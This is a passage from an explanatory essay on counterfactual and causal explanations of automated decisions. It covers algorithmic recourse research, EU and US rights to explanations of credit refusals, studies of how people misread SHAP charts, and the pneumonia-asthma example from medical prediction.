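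Beckers therefore proposes that an explanation meant to guide action should list both the variables the person should set to particular values and the variables she must not interfere with. Formally, X = x is "strongly sufficient" for an outcome along a set of variables N if setting X to x fixes every variable in N, including the outcome, whatever values the remaining variables take. Here X is the income and the deposit, and N is the savings and the bank's decision.

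Leaving a variable alone is different from keeping it constant. The applicant who earns $75,000 can get her loan with a $10,000 raise only if she lets her savings grow along with her salary. If she kept them at exactly $25,000, she would be interfering with them, and the raise would not be enough.

Beckers assumes complete knowledge of a causal model with no randomness, which no lender has. The last variable in that model is the bank's decision, so even a perfect explanation of this type shows the applicant how to get a loan, but not whether she will be able to repay it.

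### Acceptance and improvement

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the real outcome. An action can lead to acceptance without improvement if it changes an effect of the outcome.

Their example is a hospital that admits visitors only if a model predicts that they are free of Covid. In the invented data, half the visitors are vaccinated, and 91% of them are free of Covid, compared with 9% of the unvaccinated. Symptoms match infection in 95% of cases. The hospital trains a logistic regression on vaccination and symptoms. The middle column of the table gives the model's predictions, calculated from the published coefficients. The last column gives the predictions after the hospital refits the model on data that include people who followed its advice.

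| Visitor | Original chance of being free of Covid | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated, symptoms | 1% | 1% |
| Vaccinated, symptoms | 35% | 33% |
| Unvaccinated, no symptoms | 69% | 18% |
| Vaccinated, no symptoms | 99% | 93% |

With a cut-off of 50%, the original model admits everyone without symptoms and nobody with them. Taking cough drops to suppress symptoms also costs less than getting vaccinated, so refused visitors are advised to take cough drops whether the advice is based on the nearest counterfactual or on the lowest-cost action as Karimi and colleagues define it. The model then admits them, but about 95% of them have Covid.

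Acceptance-focused advice can fail even when the causal model is perfect. The model may correctly represent that cough drops do not cure an infection, but the software can still recommend them because it is designed only to change the prediction.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup change the instructions. Their method looks for the cheapest action a that gives the person a high enough chance of a good outcome:

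P(good outcome | do(a), what we know about the person) ≥ γ

Here γ is a target such as 90%. Cough drops can't meet it, because they have no effect on infection. Vaccination can, since 91% of people would be free of Covid if the hospital could vaccinate everybody in advance. (The equations have no timing, so they treat the vaccine as if it came before any infection.)

The method then has to ensure that the model's prediction reflects the improvement. If the model is accurate for people who have taken the action, their chance of acceptance is at least (γ − t) / (1 − t), where γ is the chance of improvement and t is the cut-off for acceptance. For example, a 95% chance of improvement and a 50% cut-off guarantee at least a 90% chance of acceptance.

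They compared three types of advice on simulated data about hiring programmers and Covid screening. The table gives the results for the strictest settings. "Other models" are models with similar accuracy trained on the same data.

| Data | Advice | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by other models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.3 |
| Hiring | Cheapest action for acceptance | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.1 |
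| Hiring | Cheapest action for improvement | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.2 |
| Covid | Nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.6 |
| Covid | Cheapest action for acceptance | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.5 |
| Covid | Cheapest action for improvement | 95% | 95% | 95% | 2.0 |

In the hiring data, the easy advice was to look more active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The harder advice was to get a degree or more experience. The paper concludes that other models are unlikely to accept people who follow acceptance-focused advice. That conclusion is too strong, since other models accepted at least two thirds of the people who followed such advice in hiring and nearly all of them in Covid screening.

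Applicants can fairly object to advice that takes much longer to follow. Someone who needs a job this month may reasonably prefer an afternoon on GitHub to three years at university. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup accept that gaming a model is not always wrong, for instance when the model is used for a morally questionable purpose. Their main argument is about what an institution can sensibly promise. If an employer guarantees to accept everyone who follows advice that leaves them unqualified, it must then hire unqualified people. If it gives no guarantee, applicants may follow the advice and still be refused.

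### When many people follow the advice

The last column of the Covid table shows how that can happen. Among people who took cough drops, a lack of symptoms no longer indicates a lack of infection. Once the hospital refits its model on their data, unvaccinated visitors without symptoms have a predicted chance of 18%, and the hospital turns them away. Cough drops now change the decision only for people who were already vaccinated, about 13% of those turned away under the original model.

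*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in general. It calls advice performatively valid if a refitted model still accepts everyone the original would have accepted, however much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. Assuming no hidden confounders, the paper proves that advice can fail this test in only two ways. The advice may tell people to change an effect of the outcome, as with the cough drops. Or an effect of the outcome may influence who gets advice and what they are told, even if the advice is to change a cause.

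The second way is less obvious, and they give a numerical example. Half the applicants for a programming job have a degree. Each applicant also has a level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1, which the employer cannot see. Applicants without a degree are qualified if this level is above 0.55, and those with one are qualified if it is above 0.45, so a degree helps a little. Applicants without a degree are active on GitHub only if they are qualified, while all applicants with a degree are active.

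The employer's model accepts all graduates, because 55% of them are qualified, and refuses people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity. Every refused applicant has an autonomy level of 0.55 or less. If they all get degrees, only the 18% with a level above 0.45 become qualified, but on paper they all look like the other graduates. When they make up 20% of the data for the next model, the share of graduates who are qualified falls to 43%, and the new model refuses every graduate, including people who never needed advice.

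The degree was a real cause of being qualified, and the employer's statistics about graduates were correct. The advice failed because the people who got it were not typical. An adviser who knows only that 55% of graduates are qualified would recommend a degree to these people, although each has just an 18% chance of benefiting.

An employer can rule out both problems by ignoring effects of the outcome in its decisions and its advice, but this may make the model much less accurate. König, Fokkema and colleagues find two milder conditions under which advice to change only causes stays valid. One is that the unobserved influences are new each time, as when a patient's mood varies from day to day. The other is that these influences combine with the features in certain simple ways, such as addition.

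In their experiments, one third of the data for the refitted model came from people who had followed advice. In a setting based on real college grades, the acceptance rate for people who had followed counterfactual or acceptance-focused advice fell by nearly 80%. The rate did not change in any setting for people whose advice aimed at improvement. The fall was this large partly because the researchers made effects easier to change than causes, so that both acceptance-focused methods would always choose effects. They also gave the causal methods an assumed causal model. It is not known how often real advice fails in this way, but a lender whose model relies on phone type would have good reason to worry about it.

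### What the adviser takes for granted

Even a lender that knows the right causes has to make assumptions about the applicant's life. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that an applicant can change a feature such as income in more than one way. She can change jobs or wait for a raise. If the model also uses length of employment, changing jobs resets that feature to zero, and she may be refused even though she now earns what the lender asked for. Waiting increases both features, so a smaller raise would be enough. An applicant who has heard only about income can't know that changing jobs is a mistake. Beckers's second list is meant to prevent this kind of omission.

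Another difficulty is measuring how much effort a change would take. The median absolute deviation (MAD) and similar scales come from the spread of the training data, which has little to do with effort. For one lender, a $5,000 increase in income might count the same as an extra year in a job. For another with different customers, it might take $10,000. If an applicant could qualify with either $8,000 more income or one more year in her job, the first lender's software would recommend waiting and the second's would recommend earning more. Which is harder depends on her circumstances. Someone who needs the money now can't wait a year, and someone caring for a sick parent may be unable to work more hours.

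The advice can also conflict with an applicant's other goals. Barocas and colleagues mention a person who is refused credit and advised to stay in the same job longer, but who wants to move to a job with better health insurance.

Other assumptions concern the model. A model might give higher scores to people who have been in their job for two to four years and lower scores after five, so an applicant who goes too far past the recommended value would lose what she had gained. Many lenders set an interest rate as well as approving or rejecting the loan. Advice on how to get a loan at a high rate may be useless to someone who would accept only a low one.

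The lender could tailor its advice by collecting information about each applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because advice meant to give people more control over their lives would require them to give up their privacy to a company with no duty to act in their interest.

### Choosing among true explanations

Many counterfactuals are true of the same refusal, so somebody has to choose which ones the applicant sees. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that picks the counterfactual leading to its most profitable interest rate. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that the trend towards feasible, actionable explanations makes such abuse more likely. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe explanation hacking as picking only the counterfactuals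 that serve the decision maker's interests.

Checking an explanation against the model does not reveal whether the explanation leaves out other changes that would also have worked. Suppose a bank's model would have accepted an applicant if she had either paid off a credit card or moved her savings to that bank, but the bank tells her only about the savings. Its statement is true, and rerunning the model will confirm it.

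Selecting which counterfactual to show can do harm even when the provider means well. For the black law student, the nearest record with an average predicted grade had a higher LSAT score and a different race. A provider that wants to give useful advice will tell its software not to change race, because nobody can act on that. The software will then return a record with a higher LSAT score and the same race. This gives the student something to work on, but no sign that the network would have predicted a better grade for a white student with an otherwise identical record. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race made no difference.

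Huang and Grote conclude that one counterfactual cannot serve both as advice and as evidence for challenging a decision. Advice has to concern features that a person can change, while the most useful evidence for a challenge often concerns features that she can't, such as race, sex or age. They imagine a job applicant called Kenji, who would have been hired with one more year of experience and would also have been hired if he were white. They argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, even if the extra year is the smaller change by the software's measure.

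Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want explanations to aim at understanding rather than feasible action. Huang and Grote doubt that this is enough for someone who wants to challenge a decision, because race may have changed the outcome without being the main reason for it. But showing that person every relevant counterfactual takes a lot of work, because characteristics may matter only in combination. A model might accept a woman of color if she were a white man, but not if only her race or only her gender were different. With ten such characteristics, each with two values, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

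They suggest letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. The provider would then no longer choose which counterfactuals people see, which seems the right remedy for hacking. But Barocas and colleagues had already pointed out that people can reconstruct the model with enough queries. A few dozen well-chosen queries would reveal the rule of the bank that adds salary to five times savings. Real models have many more features, so a limit of five or ten queries per applicant would reveal much less, unless applicants pooled their results.

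### Advice from partial causal knowledge

No lender has a complete causal model of its applicants, but some useful advice requires much less. The table again uses the applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000.

| What the bank knows | What it can tell her |
|---|---|
| Only its own model | "If your form had shown a salary of $100,000 and the same savings, we would have approved it." |
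| A raise does not reduce people's savings | "A raise to $100,000 will be enough." |
| People save between 10% and 30% of a raise | "A raise to $91,700 will be enough." |
| She will save 30% of a raise | "A raise to $85,000 will be enough." |

The first statement describes only the model. The second is advice, and to give it, the bank needed to know only the direction of one effect. The simple counterfactual is safe as long as no side effect of the action could lower the score, as a new job might by resetting the length of employment. Even when it is safe, it may require more change than necessary. With better knowledge of the saving rate, the bank can give less demanding advice. The last three statements also assume that the bank keeps its current rule and that the applicant does not draw on her savings, and the bank should tell her about both assumptions.

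None of these statements is about whether she would repay. To judge that, the bank has to know which features cause repayment. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, like *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), distinguish between knowing the full equations and knowing only the causal graph, which shows what affects what but not how strongly. With the equations, an adviser can estimate an action's effect on one person. In the hospital example, an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms would have had a 99.5% chance of being free of Covid if she had been vaccinated, because she is almost certainly one of the many people the vaccine protects.

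With only the graph, the adviser can estimate the effect on a group of people who are similar in features that the action does not change. Vaccination changes symptoms, so the adviser has to ignore them, and the estimate is again the 91% for visitors in general. If the hospital recorded zip codes, the estimate could be for people in the visitor's own area. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup recommend stating the figure as a probability and telling people which group it describes.

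The group estimate still assumes no hidden confounders. If people who are careful with money both save more and repay more reliably, a bank that does not measure carefulness will overestimate how much saving another $5,000 would improve an applicant's chance of repaying. The bank can tell her that the extra savings would get her the loan, but it has no basis for saying they would make her a safer borrower.

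## Explaining a refusal of credit to the person refused

European and American law both give people who are refused credit a right to some account of why. The law mostly requires a description of how the decision depended on the applicant's data. Lenders can check such descriptions against their models, but the people who receive them often mistake them for a different kind of claim.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

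The Court of Justice of the European Union made an important ruling on these explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the assessment. The authority based its order on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. When a fully automated decision seriously affects someone, the GDPR entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

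D&B gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It argued that saying more would reveal a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that CK could not understand from D&B's explanation how it had arrived at the score. But the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new.

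CK went to court again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what D&B should disclose. The expert's list included the data D&B had used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, and the value she had received for each factor. The expert also wanted D&B to list scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check D&B's answer.

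The court had good reason to want the answer checked. CK had very good credit according to the information D&B had disclosed, but the assessment behind the refusal was that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which ruled on 27 February 2025 that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The main purpose of the right is to let them contest the decision. The explanation must therefore be concise and intelligible, and paragraph 59 of the judgment rules out simply sending someone a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. A company also cannot refuse to explain a model because it is complicated.

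The word "actually" means that the explanation has to be faithful to the calculation that led to the refusal. D&B's remark about equal weighting may have correctly described how it produced the good score, but a good score does not explain a refusal. Likewise, an account of the model's correct prediction would not explain a refusal caused by a faulty server. If the Vienna court finds that D&B's two results differed, D&B has to explain how it obtained the one that led to the refusal and why the other was different.

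D&B also cannot refuse an explanation just by claiming trade secrets. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret, or other people's data, has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that particular case. The authority or court can therefore see D&B's formula even if CK never does. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

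### What varying the data can show

In paragraph 62, the Court of Justice of the European Union suggests that a company could explain a credit profile without giving the formula. The Vienna court may find it sufficient for the company to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

The lender that predicted a 12% risk of default could make a dependence claim by telling its applicant that the model would have returned 9% if her form had listed "iPhone", or 10% if it had listed £10,000 more income. A court could check both figures by ordering the model to be rerun with each change.

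Like any dependence claim, this one does not establish what causes default, what the applicant should do, or whether the lender was right to refuse her. If she learns that a different phone would have got her the loan, she can use that fact in a complaint, but she still has to argue that lenders should not base the decision on her phone.

Paragraph 62 also leaves open which data the company should vary. D&B's data on CK apparently included her sex. If D&B reported only what would have happened at a different address, she would not find out whether it would have rated a man differently. The paragraph refers to the personal data the company took into account, without limiting it to data a person can change, so CK could reasonably ask D&B to vary each item.

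### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR right applies to decisions made solely by automated means. It does not cover a decision that a loan officer makes independently after considering a model's score and the rest of the file. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover such decisions too.

*Article 86* of the AI Act, available from the AI Act Service Desk, entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies when an organization bases the decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR takes precedence for fully automated refusals.

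Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk under the EU AI Act (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). A recital to the act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, describes the right to an explanation as covering decisions based "mainly" on a system's output. A lender could therefore argue that the score was only one of several considerations.

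An explanation under Article 86 should cover more than what rerunning the model can show. To describe the system's role, the lender would have to tell the applicant how much the score counted in the decision and what the loan officer added. But the article does not require the lender to show what causes default or to defend its criteria.

It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the act's rules on high-risk systems. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to stand-alone systems, which include credit scoring, from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the regulation changes neither its wording nor its starting date, so it began to apply on 2 August 2026, the act's general application date according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

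Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies them, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Article 86 may therefore not yet apply to credit scoring. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that the legislators chose not to postpone Article 86.

Another amended provision, Article 111(2), seems to favor the lender. If a high-risk system is in service before the postponed rules take effect, the act applies to the companies that supply or use it only if its design changes significantly from that date on. (The ban on certain AI practices applies regardless, and public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.) Every credit model now in use entered service before December 2027, so on this reading people refused credit today cannot rely on Article 86, although it is formally in force. A private lender that keeps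 its model unchanged might remain exempt even after 2027. For now, the GDPR gives applicants a much firmer basis for seeking an explanation.

### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders had to explain credit refusals long before machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that denies an application to tell the applicant why, even if an advanced algorithm made the decision (CU Times, 2022).

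Regulation B, which implements the act, requires these reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the regulation adds that the lender must name the factors it actually used, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to creditworthiness. Its example is the age of a car. A lender whose model relied mainly on which phone an applicant had would have to give a reason such as "type of phone".

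The lender does not have to say how a factor counted against the applicant. It may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether she had lived at her address for too short a time.

A principal reason is more like a feature attribution than a counterfactual, because it identifies what did most to lower the score. It also depends on a baseline in the same way. The commentary accepts comparisons with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and also comparisons with all applicants. Suppose that a simple scoring system has two factors and a pass mark of 65:

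| | Points for income | Points for time in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Average of applicants who barely passed | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 25 | 70 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 10 points short on income and 5 on time in her job, so income is the principal reason for the refusal. Compared with all applicants, she is 5 points short on income and 15 on time in her job, so time in her job is the principal reason. The lender can choose either comparison.

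She also cannot learn from the principal reason what would have been enough for approval. If she had scored 50 for income, like the people who barely passed, her total would have been 60 and the lender would still have refused her. An explanation of the kind in paragraph 62 of the European judgment would give her that information, but it might not identify the factor that lowered her score the most.

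The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars about how these duties apply to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered credit decisions that rely on complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) warned lenders not to tick a reason on the CFPB's sample form if it was not their real reason.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, updated on April 2, 2026, also lists them as withdrawn. But the circulars only advised the authorities that enforce the law, so withdrawing them did not change the act or Regulation B. Lenders that use complex models still have to give specific principal reasons, though they no longer have the bureau's guidance on how to do it.

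### What people read into an explanation

An explanation that satisfies the law can still mislead the person who gets it. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card before but had no training in machine learning. The participants looked at the case of Alex, an invented applicant for a higher card limit who had been given a score of 31 by a neural network.

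Each participant saw three explanations of this score, one at a time: a SHAP chart of how much each feature had contributed, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change as one feature varied. For each explanation, they had to say which features mattered most, whether a particular value had helped or hurt Alex, what would happen if that value increased, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. None of the explanations contained the answers to all four questions.

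All nine participants read the SHAP chart correctly when they ranked the features and said which values had helped or hurt. But four also inferred from a feature's contribution which way to change its value. One reasoned that three features had "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them".

That can easily be wrong, for example if the model gives lower scores to people who have stayed in one job for too long.

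People misread the other explanations too. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the counterfactual mattered most to the original score, although a counterfactual shows only a small change that would have been enough to get a different result. All nine treated the steepness or shape of a curve as a measure of importance.

Showing participants all three explanations together did not reliably correct their misunderstandings. Some picked a favorite and used the others to confirm what they already thought. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable new explanation did not reliably correct the misunderstandings either, because it never pointed out what was wrong with participants' earlier reasoning.

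Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that tells users when the explanation on the screen cannot answer their question, gives the reason, and then shows an explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people. Some participants got only an explanation with a short note about its meaning. Others could also question a limited chatbot that pointed out what an explanation could not show but offered no alternative. The rest used the full version.

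Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without using the chatbot. Six of the questions could not be answered from the explanation, so the right response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave the right response.

| Explanation and type of question | Note only | Limited chatbot | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart, unanswerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
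| SHAP chart, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Curves, unanswerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The improvement seems real, because with the SHAP chart, people who used the chatbots also did better on the answerable questions. They should have done worse on those if the chatbots had simply taught them to say "cannot tell" more often. Even with the full chatbot, people still got about a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

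The 28.7% covers questions about the direction of a change, what the applicant could do, and the model's treatment of other people, so we cannot tell from it how many people made the mistake about direction. The participants were also judging strangers' applications and were tested immediately after using the chatbot. People who have just been refused a loan might read more carefully, or more hopefully.

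Lenders mostly send letters, and the study did not test a letter with a printed warning. The weakest group did get a note, but it described only what the explanation communicates. Adding a sentence about what the explanation does not show might help and would cost almost nothing, and a lender could easily test this on its own customers.

The researchers estimated that 77.5% of the participants' questions to the chatbots could not be answered from the explanation on the screen. For the SHAP chart, the most common of these questions were about what the applicant could do to change the score. A lender that sends only a SHAP chart should expect many people to look for advice in it.

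### What legal experts make of the same tools

Lawyers who work on AI have trouble with these explanations as well. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) contacted about thirty experts on the GDPR. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The experts imagined advising a bank whose model had refused two customers, only one of whom really was a high risk.

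The experts saw a SHAP chart for the whole model and two of three explanations for the individual customer: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and a pair of rules for refusal and acceptance. Most found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. They thought the chart for the whole model was of little use to someone who wanted to contest a refusal. One suspected it was misleading, because it seemed to suggest that a customer could improve her chances by moving money from savings to a checking account.

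The counterfactual is the closest of these to what the Court of Justice had in mind in paragraph 62. A small majority thought it would help a customer contest the decision, but the experts generally considered it inadequate for checking that the decision was lawful and fair. One pointed out that customers could use it to check that the bank had entered their data correctly. Another could not see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination.

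Whether the model had been right about the customer made little difference to the experts' answers. This makes sense, since the explanations describe how the model reached its prediction, not whether the customer would have repaid. The study is valuable for the reasons the experts gave. Its six answers about counterfactuals are too few to show what lawyers in general think, and State and colleagues do not claim that they do.

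### When the lender chooses the explanation

That study assumed the bank was honest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the law cannot assume this. A company debugging its own model wants the most informative explanation it can get, but a bank that has refused an applicant wants an explanation that the applicant cannot use against it.

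The bank can get an explanation that suits it without lying. A complicated model's prediction usually has no single correct explanation, and the bank chooses the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. In one example, two models for a diabetes dataset agreed on 94% of predictions but could have quite different SHAP values for the same person.

Counterfactuals give the bank even more choice. On a standard German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another, so the bank's choice of model influences which ones exist.

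An explanation can also make a worthless model look credible. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP values of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same type of model trained on random labels. An applicant therefore cannot tell from a chart of SHAP values whether the model has learned anything.

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations become redundant if an independent examiner is able to check them. Checking them requires running the model, and someone who can run the model can test it for discrimination directly, with data and measures that the bank did not choose. They conclude that explanations of single decisions are trivial or harmful when the two sides have opposed interests.

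This is a convincing argument against using a bank's explanation as evidence that its model is fair. A regulator should run its own tests. It is less convincing as an argument that the applicant gains nothing from the explanation. She usually cannot run the model, and some of what the bank tells her, such as "With an income of £34,000 we would have approved you", is definitely true or false, whatever else the bank has left out.

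Such a statement is especially useful when the bank's data are wrong. Suppose she earns £42,000 but somebody typed £24,000. A copy of her data reveals the mistake, and the statement about £34,000 shows that the mistake led to the refusal. The bank has little reason to hide such an error, because it has turned away a customer it wanted. Her interests and the bank's are opposed over whether the model is fair, but much less so over whether her income is recorded correctly.

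The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the right to check the accuracy of one's data comes from the general right of access to those data, not from the right to an explanation. An applicant should therefore ask for both the data and an explanation. If the bank told her only that an iPhone would have changed the result, she might never look at the income entry.

Similarly, in CK's case, D&B's interests were opposed to hers, and its explanation was poor. But the explanation included a score, which she and the Vienna court could see was inconsistent with the refusal.

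### One refusal worded three ways

Suppose that the lender's model uses five entries from the refused applicant's form. They are an income of £24,000, savings of £5,000, a credit card debt of £3,000, three years in her job, and an Android phone. The model predicts a 12% risk of default, and the lender refuses everyone above 10%. A letter that claims too much might read:

> We refused your application because you are a high-risk borrower. The main causes of your risk are your low income and your choice of phone. To become more creditworthy, you should earn more and switch to an iPhone. Our model treats all applicants objectively, so you can be confident that this decision was fair.

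The lender has evidence for almost none of this. It knows what its model predicted about her and which entries affected the prediction, but it does not know that her income or phone would cause her to default. The last sentence is a claim about justification that no explanation of the model could support.

An accurate letter would keep to the data, the prediction and the effect of changing each entry:

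> We refused your application because our model predicted a 12% risk that you would not repay, and we refuse all applications above 10%. The model used these entries: income £24,000, savings £5,000, card debt £3,000, three years in your job, Android phone. Please tell us if any of them is wrong. We would have approved you if your form had shown an income of £34,000, a card debt of £1,000, or an iPhone, with everything else the same. No change to your savings or your time in your job would have been enough by itself. These results describe our model. They do not show what would make you more likely to repay, and they are not advice. You can ask a member of our staff to review the decision, and you can contest it.

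The lender can verify every figure by running the model. Because the lender reports on all five entries, it cannot leave out an awkward one. The applicant learns that her phone made the difference between a loan and a refusal, and she can object to that. If the model used dozens of features, the lender could not list everything in a short letter, but it could state its rule for choosing what to include, such as the smallest change to each entry that would have reversed the refusal on its own, where one exists.

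To add advice, the lender has to consider what she would actually do. If she pays £2,000 off her card, the money has to come from somewhere. Suppose it comes from her savings. The lender reruns her form with a card debt of £1,000 and savings of £3,000, and the model predicts 9.5%. It then looks up what happened to earlier applicants who followed the same kind of advice, and adds a paragraph to the accurate letter:

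> We will approve you if you pay £2,000 off your card from your savings and apply again by 30 June with nothing else on your form changed. We will not change our model or our 10% limit for you before then. Last year 200 people followed similar advice and applied again, and we approved 184 of them. The other 16 had since taken on new debts or lost income. The payment would leave you with £3,000 in savings. We do not know whether it would make you more likely to repay our loan.

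The record of 200 people tests whether the advice leads to approval in practice, where other things on the form may change. It can't show whether the advice helps people repay, because careful people may be more likely both to follow it and to repay. To find out, the lender could send the advice to a random half of the people it refuses, lend to everyone in both halves, and compare how many repay.

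## Using explanations in medical decisions

Doctors often can't test advice the way a lender can, by giving it to randomly chosen applicants and seeing who repays. In the 1990s, researchers on a project based in Pittsburgh wanted to know which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. Sending seriously ill people home at random would have been unethical, so they trained models on the records of past patients. One pattern in those records became a standard example of a dependence that helps a model predict but would be dangerous to act on.

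### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals. Each record had 46 features from the start of the hospital stay, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died in hospital. The researchers trained eight models on 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352.

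The goal was a model that could identify a large group of patients who were almost certain to survive. Of the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

One of the eight consisted of simple if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) shows why overall accuracy was the wrong target for it. The most accurate version, at 90%, labeled 422 of the 451 test patients who died as low-risk. To get the death rate in the low-risk group down to 1%, the researchers had to count a missed death as 30 times worse than a false alarm. That version labeled 35% of patients as low-risk and was only 45% accurate overall.

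The papers from the 1990s mention asthma only as one of the recorded features. Caruana, who had worked on the original project, later reported with Lou and other colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the rule-based system had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana and colleagues say these patients' risk would have been much higher without hospital treatment.

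Suppose 6% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A prediction of 6% is then correct for an asthmatic patient whom doctors treat as they always have. It would be useful for comparing death rates between hospitals, the database's main purpose. But a hospital that sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 7% would send these patients home, and 20% of them would die.

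Cooper and colleagues had stated that using their models in this way assumes that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption fails for asthmatic patients. More testing on the same kind of records could not have revealed this, because every patient in the database was in hospital.

Asthma may really have lowered these patients' risk by leading doctors to treat them more intensively, so the link between asthma and survival is not necessarily spurious. But even a perfect estimate of asthma's effect under that practice would be the wrong number for deciding who can go home, because that decision depends on comparing each patient's risk at home with their risk in hospital.

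### What a transparent model can show

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one of its datasets, a network could tell a patient who died from one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, but they knew ways to fix that, such as removing the asthma feature. They worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got especially intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

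Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that people can read directly on the same 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from ten pairs of features:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature changes the score, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The model distinguished a patient who died from one who survived 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 84.3% for logistic regression.

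The curves are the model, so Rudin's objection to simplified explanations doesn't apply. The graph for asthma still shows a lower risk, which a doctor can see at a glance. But the model doesn't contain the reason, since none of the 46 features records what treatment a patient received. It takes medical knowledge to see that the low risk depends on intensive care.

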